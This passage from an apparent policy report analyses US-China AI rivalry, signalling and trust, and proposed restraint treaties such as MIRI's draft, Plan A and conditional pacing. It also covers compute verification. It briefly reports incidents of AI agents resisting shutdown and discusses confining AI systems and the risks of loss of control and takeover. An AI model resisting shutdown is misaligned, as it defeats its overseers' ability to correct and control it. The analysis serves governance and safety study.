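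*China Daily*, another state newspaper, saw the essay as a way to slow Chinese AI, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the newspaper's remark that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." *China Daily* still wanted the Chinese and American governments to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

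Government spokespeople were more restrained. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that on 14 September Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry. Chinese authorities also released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The next day, Guo called for governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

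Schaefer interprets this as a sign that the government takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Samm Sacks of New America describes similar evidence in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026). A September report linked to China's internet regulator covers risks as severe as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends evaluating systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. The new framework also responds to recent incidents in which AI agents resisted being shut down.

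*China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that Chen's essay, by contrast, worries mostly about foreigners using AI to spread political rumours, collect secrets and attack infrastructure, and that it names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats. The law professor Henry Gao concludes that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the warnings reflect a view that Beijing should move faster in using AI to find software flaws and defend itself.

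Both readings can be true, because the people who write safety standards and the minister who runs the spy service have different jobs. Schaefer's interpretation fits the September statements best. But the new documents mostly recommend tests and safeguards, and nobody in Beijing has told Chinese laboratories to train more slowly. Fear of American models that find software flaws may lead Chinese officials to improve safety rules, build similar models, or both.

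### Chinese experts on restraint

Some of China's most respected computer scientists have supported limits on AI that would apply to every country. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a non-binding statement on red lines for AI. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. American laboratory employees expressed a similar fear about recursive self-improvement in 2026. Yao is well regarded by the Chinese leadership, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work.

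Others see a slowdown as a trap. In Qi's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments have not produced an overwhelming lead. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, says an AI company raises its valuation when people come to see it as strategic infrastructure. He adds that the long-term risks should still be taken seriously.

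A slowdown would keep China behind if it limited the speed of progress, but not if it capped how capable models could become. Suppose that models in both countries improve by 10 points a year on some test and the Americans are 5 points ahead, which is a lead of six months. If both sides halve their speed, the gap is still 5 points but China needs a year to cover it. If both sides instead continue at the original speed up to a ceiling, the Americans would stop when they reached it and China would catch up six months later.

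Amodei's plan is mostly about speed, and its chip controls are meant to widen the gap with China, so the Chinese critics are right about his proposal. They have less reason to object to a ceiling on capabilities, which would let China catch up in models, although the United States would still have far more chips if the agreement collapsed. Beijing has not proposed a ceiling. The 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan and WAICO's stated aims contain no limit on capabilities.

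### Accommodation and defiance

China has usually answered American restrictions with its own. After the October 2022 chip controls, it complained to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron. In December 2024, a day after another round of chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

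China has been more accommodating when a measure applies equally to both sides and doesn't hold China back. Examples are the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026, and the November understanding on military decisions, none of which stops China from building anything.

Treasury Secretary Bessent credits the American lead for Beijing's interest in talking, but the timing allows other explanations. Mint reports that the September agreement was part of an eight-point package that also included $30 billion of reciprocal tariff reductions. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks in New York days earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given both governments a reason to talk, regardless of which was ahead. Cooperation can also stop for unrelated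 reasons, as in July 2024, when Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

American concessions do not reliably lead China to accommodate the United States either. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. The clearest exchange of concessions came in October 2025, when each side suspended a measure that the other could not tolerate, but that single case concerned trade and export rules rather than the danger of AI. There are too few cases, and Chinese leaders deliberate too secretly, to say how much of Beijing's policy is a response to Washington and how much it would have pursued anyway.

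No American government has offered China the best chips in return for verified limits on its frontier AI, so nobody knows whether Beijing would agree. Beijing may value such an offer less than it would have in 2022, after four years of learning to manage without the best chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's compute.

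## Judging a rival's intentions

Governments have to infer a rival's aims from what it builds, what its leaders say and how it has behaved before, and most of this evidence fits more than one explanation. Beijing, for example, may have refused Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 to prepare for a contest it meant to win, or to protect itself against another American cut-off of chip supplies.

### Deterrence and the spiral

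The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two standard explanations of a rival's hostile behavior in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival is expansionist and tests how much others will tolerate, so the remedy is strength. It learns from a concession that pressure works and demands more, as Hitler did after Britain and France gave him part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In the spiral model, the rival mostly wants to be safe and arms out of fear, so the remedy is reassurance. Threats frighten it further, and each side's precautions create the hostility they were supposed to guard against. Many historians describe the years before 1914 this way.

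A government that misjudges a rival's intentions makes things worse, because expansionist and frightened rivals call for opposite policies. Relaxing chip controls helps an expansionist China towards a decisive lead, while tightening them gives a frightened China a reason to race. Either motive would lead China to respond to the controls by building its own chips, so the fact that it has done so does not show which one is driving it.

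Jervis believed that leaders tend to see more hostility than there is. Leaders who do not plan to attack assume that their rival knows this, so when it arms anyway, they conclude that it is planning aggression. An American official who is sure that chip controls are defensive may take Chinese anger about them as a sign of ambition, and a Chinese official can make the same mistake about American anger over rare earth controls.

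Attempts to reassure a rival are also easy to misread. In War on the Rocks, an organiser of a Sino-American crisis simulation in the 2010s recalls that the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier could now attack at less risk to itself.

*The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) reviews research on why people discount a rival's conciliatory moves. In one experiment, Americans were more likely to support a disarmament plan if told it came from President Reagan than if told the same plan came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The political scientist Ole Holsti found an extreme case in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who put bad Soviet behaviour down to the Soviet Union's nature and good behaviour down to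 its circumstances. Someone who reasons like this cannot learn anything reassuring from what a rival does. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

### Signals that only a trustworthy state would send

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains how a state can show a rival that it is trustworthy. He calls a state trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, as both players do in a trust dilemma. Any state can claim to be trustworthy, so talk reveals little. A costly signal is a step that a trustworthy state would risk but a state planning to exploit its partner would not.

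Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 medium-range missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The next year Gorbachev promised to cut his forces by half a million men and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe, which a leader planning to invade western Europe would be unlikely to do. Even so, according to research that Ghosn and Bayram quote, the first President Bush had doubts about Gorbachev until the Berlin Wall fell.

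A signal of trustworthiness works only if it hurts a cheat more than an honest state, so simply spending money fails, as it did in Patell and Guest's model. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a trustworthy state, and fooling its rival is worth 15 to an untrustworthy one. Either state can signal by admitting inspectors, but would lose secrets worth 3, and the inspectors would catch a cheat nine times in ten. The trustworthy state still gains 7. The untrustworthy one can expect only 1.5 from cheating, less than the 3 it would lose in secrets, so it refuses inspectors unless it has decided to keep the agreement after all.

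Governments could send several such signals about AI:

| Signal | Cost to a sincere state | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting inspections | Exposes technical secrets and perhaps weaknesses | A lot if inspectors can go anywhere, little if the host chooses the sites |
| Publishing safety tests | Embarrassing results and hints about what its models can do | That its laboratories test their models, but little about its aims, since a state bent on dominance also wants AI it can control |
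| Forgoing a capability, such as automated hacking | Falls behind if the rival does not follow | A lot if outsiders can check and rebuilding the capability would take years, less if engineers could retrain a model in weeks |
| Relaxing chip controls | Speeds up the rival, and the seller cannot take back chips it has delivered | That the seller can live with a stronger rival, unless it has another motive |

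Rendall and colleagues take the licensed sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But the sales earn Nvidia a lot of money, and the commerce secretary had talked about addicting Chinese developers to American technology, so Beijing had little reason to see the sales as goodwill. American statements are just as mixed. The 2026 National Defense Strategy says that the United States does not seek to "strangle" or "humiliate" China, yet it also calls for a favourable balance of power in Asia.

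Chinese laboratories give away models that a government seeking a monopoly might be expected to keep. This looks like evidence that Beijing is not seeking one, but giving models away is also good business for companies that are short of chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that the laboratories' leaders reported no pressure to stop, while press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. If Beijing restricts models once they become powerful, its earlier openness will seem to have been motivated more by convenience than by generosity.

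A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret, because a frightened state may not want its rival to see how far behind it is.

### Is China racing to AGI?

American policy since 2022 has often assumed that China is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, titled an essay about this assumption "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the stronger versions of the claim come almost exclusively from the West, that many of the people promoting it stand to gain, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

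Transformer's history of the story draws on a paper he co-wrote, so the two are not independent. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in requests for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. The companies' motives do not show what China is actually doing.

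The sceptics' evidence on that is fairly strong. China's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the country's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

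Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The consultancy Sinolytics reports that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, stressed the importance of AGI in April 2023, and that Guangdong and Anhui provinces then issued guidelines for building it. But the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so the statement may have been less ambitious than it sounds in English. In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of finance over five years, less than a quarter of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Reuters reported that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that it regards their knowledge as strategic.

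The most interesting counter-evidence comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which influenced the American chip controls. Its researchers Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring approaches to AGI other than large language models, including putting AI into machines that act in the physical world. If they are right, an analyst who looks only for giant language models and data centres could miss a serious effort.

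On balance, the Chinese government is competing hard in AI but has not organised a sprint to AGI. This reveals less about its intentions than sceptics sometimes suggest, because China has also lacked the chips for a sprint and so might have behaved much the same even if it wanted one. Its policy could also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has moved in cycles between favouring control and favouring growth as its view of its own technological and economic position has changed. Rendall and colleagues warn that the American story of a race, though now a fiction, could become true if it takes hold and China feels compelled to race.

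### Each side's record

American hawks, who favour a hard line on China, judge its intentions more by its conduct than by its plans. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI data centres to benefit China. American intelligence agencies say that Chinese hackers have broken into the networks of American power and water systems so that they can disrupt them in a war. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, so hawks doubt that any Chinese laboratory is purely commercial.

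Most of this evidence fits both models. A frightened state that is behind in technology would also steal it and want a way to hurt a stronger enemy. The Pentagon uses commercial AI too, though an American company can refuse its terms and sue, as Anthropic did.

Broken promises are better evidence about whether an agreement would last. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw such attacks fall, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Xi also said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, but it later installed missiles there. In 1984 China promised to preserve Hong Kong's freedoms for 50 years after taking the territory back in 1997, but it imposed a severe security law there in 2020. However, China has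 announced no nuclear test since signing the test ban treaty in 1996, although American officials have accused it of conducting small tests in secret.

Chinese officials can draw up a similar list for the United States. In 1982 Washington said it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. It still sells arms there, arguing that the promise depended on China pursuing a peaceful settlement. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. It abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped to overthrow its government in 2011. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether the United States would keep an agreement after the next presidential election.

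Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that people should judge a state by its aggression abroad rather than by whether it is a democracy, and that by this test the United States is more dangerous than China. This usefully corrects the assumption that autocracies are always the threat. But the article does not mention China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam or its military pressure on Taiwan. China was also weak for much of the last century, so it had fewer chances to intervene far from home. Neither country's record shows how it would behave with a decisive lead in AI.

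### What hostile language does

Leaders who describe a rival as evil may find it harder to make a deal with it later. Ghosn and Bayram tested this with a survey experiment that YouGov ran in the United States in October and November 2018. All the participants read that American military and intelligence chiefs wanted to cooperate with Iran against ISIS, and that a senator, invented for the study, had recently come to agree. Half read that he had previously said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. The other half read that he had called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil. The researchers also varied the senator's party.

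The analysis covered 908 responses on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). When the senator was a Republican, average support fell from 2.85 to 2.45 if he had used the hostile language. The estimated share strongly supporting cooperation fell from 20 to 9 per cent, and the share strongly opposed rose from 7 to 16 per cent. When the senator was a Democrat, these shares changed by only about four percentage points.

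Falcucci's letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites research of this kind to criticise Dario Amodei's description of China as a "grave danger". The experiment does not support that criticism, because it concerned Iran and compared dehumanising language with flat opposition, whereas "grave danger" is an ordinary political warning. It also measured voters' opinions, and voters may care less about a technical agreement on AI than about working with Iran. Still, cooperation does carry political risk. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for joint regulation of AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

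### How little trust an agreement needs

Governments can make an agreement without first settling all this, because checking can replace much of the trust. In the earlier worked example with the higher risks of catastrophe, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 per cent likely to do the same. If inspectors would catch a cheating rival half the time, early enough for the state to rejoin the race on equal terms, the threshold falls to 47 per cent. If they would catch it nine times in ten, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. If the rival's inspectors are equally good, so that the state could not expect to get away with cheating either, it falls to about 5 per cent.

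Checking can even restrain a state that would like to cheat. With the lower risks of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.90, shared restraint 0.70 and a mutual race 0.48. If a state knows that being caught cheating will set off a mutual race, it does better to keep the agreement when the chance of being caught is above about 48 per cent. Another state can believe that its rival is in this position even if it thoroughly distrusts that rival.

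China's record on the ozone layer shows that a treaty violation can be fixed without other countries having to decide whether a government was dishonest or merely careless. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Beijing cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

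Beijing worries about the American habit of openly withdrawing from agreements when a new president takes office, and inspectors are less help against that. Chinese leaders would need to be confident that their laboratories could restart quickly enough to avoid falling decisively behind if Washington ended a pause.

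## Agreements for mutual restraint

Several groups of researchers have tried to design an agreement on AI that would hold even if each government expected the other to cheat. They disagree about what it should limit, when the limits should begin and how long they should last.

### Three designs

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the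 ban would stop companies from training new models at a scale they have already reached.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with 16 or fewer chips could therefore run small experiments without monitoring but could not train a forbidden model in any useful time.

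A limit on computing would weaken every year if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would need about 240 times as many today. They therefore propose also banning research into more powerful general AI, though they concede that banning research is usually a bad idea. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

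The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the "AI 2027" scenario, prefers a managed slowdown. Its director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its "Plan A" as a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the project gives the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

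In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They move nearly all chips into data centres that both can inspect, make AI research public and agree on a limit to how capable models may be. They raise the limit together until 2035, when AI systems match the top human experts, and then pause until 2040 while those systems work on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the plan, engineers would rely mainly on confining the systems to guarded data centres during the pause. He does not think confinement would work on a superintelligence.

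The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less sure that restraint is needed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the American government work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI. In the meantime, the paper recommends 23 preparations that would be worth making even if the danger turned out to be small, including building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, tightening chip export controls and using the official talks with China to write joint guidelines. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of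 pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

| | MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Plan A (2026) | Conditional pacing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Size of training runs, unmonitored chips, and research into more powerful general AI | How capable models may be, and where companies keep and use chips | Automated AI research likely to cause severe harm |
| Level | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² | A shared ceiling that rises to the level of top human experts | Not yet set |
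| Who joins first | United States and China, then nearly every other country | United States and China, with others as observers who share the benefits | American companies, with talks between Washington and Beijing |
| When limits begin | When the treaty takes effect | With the deal in 2029, then a full pause in 2035 | When a company crosses a threshold |
| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Destruction of data centres on both sides | Domestic incentives, no international penalty |
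| How it ends | After researchers have solved alignment problems for years and governments have set up a monitored global project | When governments trust the AI systems, around 2040 | When further automation is safe enough |

Waiting for a threshold before imposing limits avoids unnecessary restrictions if the danger never arrives. But somebody has to measure the danger, and the early evidence conflicts. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models starting a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had seen no acceleration by August 2026. If an agreement took effect when progress sped up, the two sides could disagree about whether it was already in force. Scher and colleagues want limits now because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control every use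 of it as well as the training of new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

The drafts also differ on who decides. MIRI's treaty sets up a council of the United States and China that acts only by consensus, so a deadlock leaves the ban in place. The same rule covers surprise inspections, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. Baruch opposed a veto over punishment in 1946 for a similar reason. The treaty partly makes up for this weakness by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering. Plan A is vaguer. A critic's forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls it only half a deal because it explains how governments would watch the chips but not how they would make decisions. The two governments would have to decide together every time they raised the ceiling.

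### One country or two

Critics of restraint usually assume that only one side would stop. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues quote this warning to answer it, but it is largely right about unilateral restraint.

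Scher and colleagues think that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates 12 months, using a model in which the follower starts six months behind. At first, about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, but it has less to copy as it closes the gap. A leader can therefore stop for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely. In Gan's model, some American safety rules could make the world less safe. They would lower the chance that an American system caused a catastrophe, but would also slow American companies late in the race, when the follower could catch up and have very capable systems of its own.

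If both countries stop racing, neither loses ground to the other. Both save the cost of the race, face less risk of catastrophe and can continue safety research, and they can spend part of these gains on monitoring. Gan finds that an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. But both countries racing is still an equilibrium in the model, so two governments that would both benefit from a deal may never make one.

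### What arms control suggests

Rivals have rarely agreed to limit their weapons. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that a state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but that information may help a rival attack it. Agreements are therefore easiest when each side can check the other without learning much else.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, which satellites could count. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States only 1,054, which the Americans could accept partly because they were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted more to the launchers they were allowed, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the decade. Governments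 that limited chips but ignored algorithms would make a similar mistake.

A companion treaty limiting missile defences lasted thirty years. A nationwide defence would have needed large radars that took years to build and were easy to see, so each side could expect time to respond if the other cheated. Violations of an AI agreement would come with less warning. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them before it could break out of the agreement. Their proposed treaty leaves the chips in place so that people can go on using today's AI, and they admit that a violator might then move quickly.

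The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned a class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth in 1992. After governments had spent years negotiating an inspection system, the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman give a similar explanation of why such deals fail.

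The United States unilaterally gave up its biological weapons in 1969, largely because it saw little military use for them and had nuclear weapons. Governments find it much harder to give up something they think will decide the balance of power, and many now think AI will. An AI agreement therefore needs terms closer to those of the missile treaties, with limits on things each side can count and enough time to react to a breach.

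### Third countries, companies and the follower

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest country to reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, denying chips to everyone else, and sanctioning countries that still refused to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. Those few exceptions were tolerable, but a single country outside an AI agreement could be enough to produce superintelligence.

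The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is more encouraging because it restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Access to chips would be a powerful incentive of the same kind while so few countries can make them. Plan A would also give other countries data centres and a share of the wealth from AI. But dozens of companies around the world are expected to catch up under the plan, and each new power makes enforcement more complicated. Europe's data centres, for example, might have to be within reach of both American and Chinese forces, and the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them if Europe cheated.

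Companies would lose money under any of these designs. Conditional pacing would cost them least, because they could keep selling their existing models. Plan A's defenders predict very fast growth despite the slowdown. In the scenario, every American receives a dividend worth $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The forecast assumes that AI at the level of top experts can transform an economy within a few years, so it will not reassure investors who doubt that.

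Making all research public would weaken one commercial motive for racing, because competitors could copy any improvement. It would also weaken the motive to fund safety research, so governments would have to subsidise it. Companies would fight to keep their trade secrets.

China, as the follower, would gain the most from Plan A. In the scenario, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 per cent, and public research has closed the gap in methods. Plan A gives this as one reason China would sign. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a mostly sympathetic critique, warns that it would also put China in a much better position to win a race if the deal collapsed. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese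 dominance. Negotiators could address the concern by keeping the limits on chips unequal, as the missile limits were in 1972, though China would then have less reason to agree.

### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

Plan A calls for companies to keep building data centres, which would give them more means of breaking the agreement even while everyone keeps it. The reason is that inspectors can guard chips, whereas algorithms leak. More chips would also let companies use methods that are less efficient but easier to supervise, such as models that reason in written steps people can read.

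Forethought calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) would go about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

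These figures are probably too dramatic. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that computing power is not the only input and that some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If such steps made up a fifth of the original year, no number of chips could shorten the explosion to less than about ten weeks, which would still leave governments very little time.

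Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, or its rival would destroy them. Both countries would then rely on small reserves of chips, split between them in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

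Forethought doubts that either side could detect a breach and destroy the data centres within days, before the violator had finished or had moved its models elsewhere. Its main doubt is whether a government would carry out the strikes. Just as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, China would leave American data centres alone for fear of losing its own. The strikes would have to destroy factories and robots too, or the violator could quickly rebuild, so carrying out the threat could wreck most of both economies. China's computing power would also fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Forethought suggests that AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

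Its other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The stock of chips would stay small, but the new algorithms could leak to hidden projects, and the most efficient ones may be harder to supervise. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software, because governments can build more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips that had become valuable. This seems right, since starting with few chips keeps both options open.

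Gan models the same problem as a limit on how long a pause can last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that secretly restarted could catch up with the paused leader sooner, leaving the leader less time to respond. In his example, this response time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six after two years, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides would extend that limit to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the joint research, would extend it to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

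Gan's numbers are illustrative, and one assumption counts heavily against Plan A. In his example computing power doubles every six months, while Plan A expects it to double roughly every 18 months after 2034. At that rate everything would take about three times as long, and the 18.9 months might stretch to nearly five years. But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, which shortens the time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader.

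### How long to wait

Supporters of a long halt and of Plan A disagree about how long an agreement can survive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the Plan A team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the slowdown would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years intact. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted 15 years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

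Hidden projects are the other reason for haste. The team thinks inspectors could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The post still gives a chance of around 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake the participants or force them to abandon the deal.

The same author thinks that a badly run slowdown could be worse than none, because it would use up political support and leave more chips in the world. He seems to think much depends on how the time is used, since he puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50 per cent after ten years of a crude limit on computing power, and 20 per cent without a slowdown. These are personal guesses from someone who helped write the plan.

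Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments can end a long halt early if it turns out to be easy. They are sceptical of the research Plan A relies on, because the first human-level systems may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. If AI systems as good as the top human experts can safely do most of the alignment research, ten years may be enough, and a longer halt would only give the agreement more time to fail. If they cannot, governments would need to maintain the agreement for longer than such agreements usually last.

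## Whether compliance can be verified

Every design for mutual restraint assumes that each government can check what the other does with its chips. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips exist, where they are, what the declared ones are running, whether that work follows the rules, and whether anyone has hidden a data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would need only one gap in these checks. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret site, the government would build a secret site.

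Two reports from July 2025 examine how inspectors might verify compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, found a plausible answer to every method of cheating it considered, but much of the equipment needed did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but would be able to after about five years of serious effort. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent.

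Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed for three months could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Enforcing that treaty would therefore require catching much smaller projects than these methods are designed to detect.

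### Counting the chips

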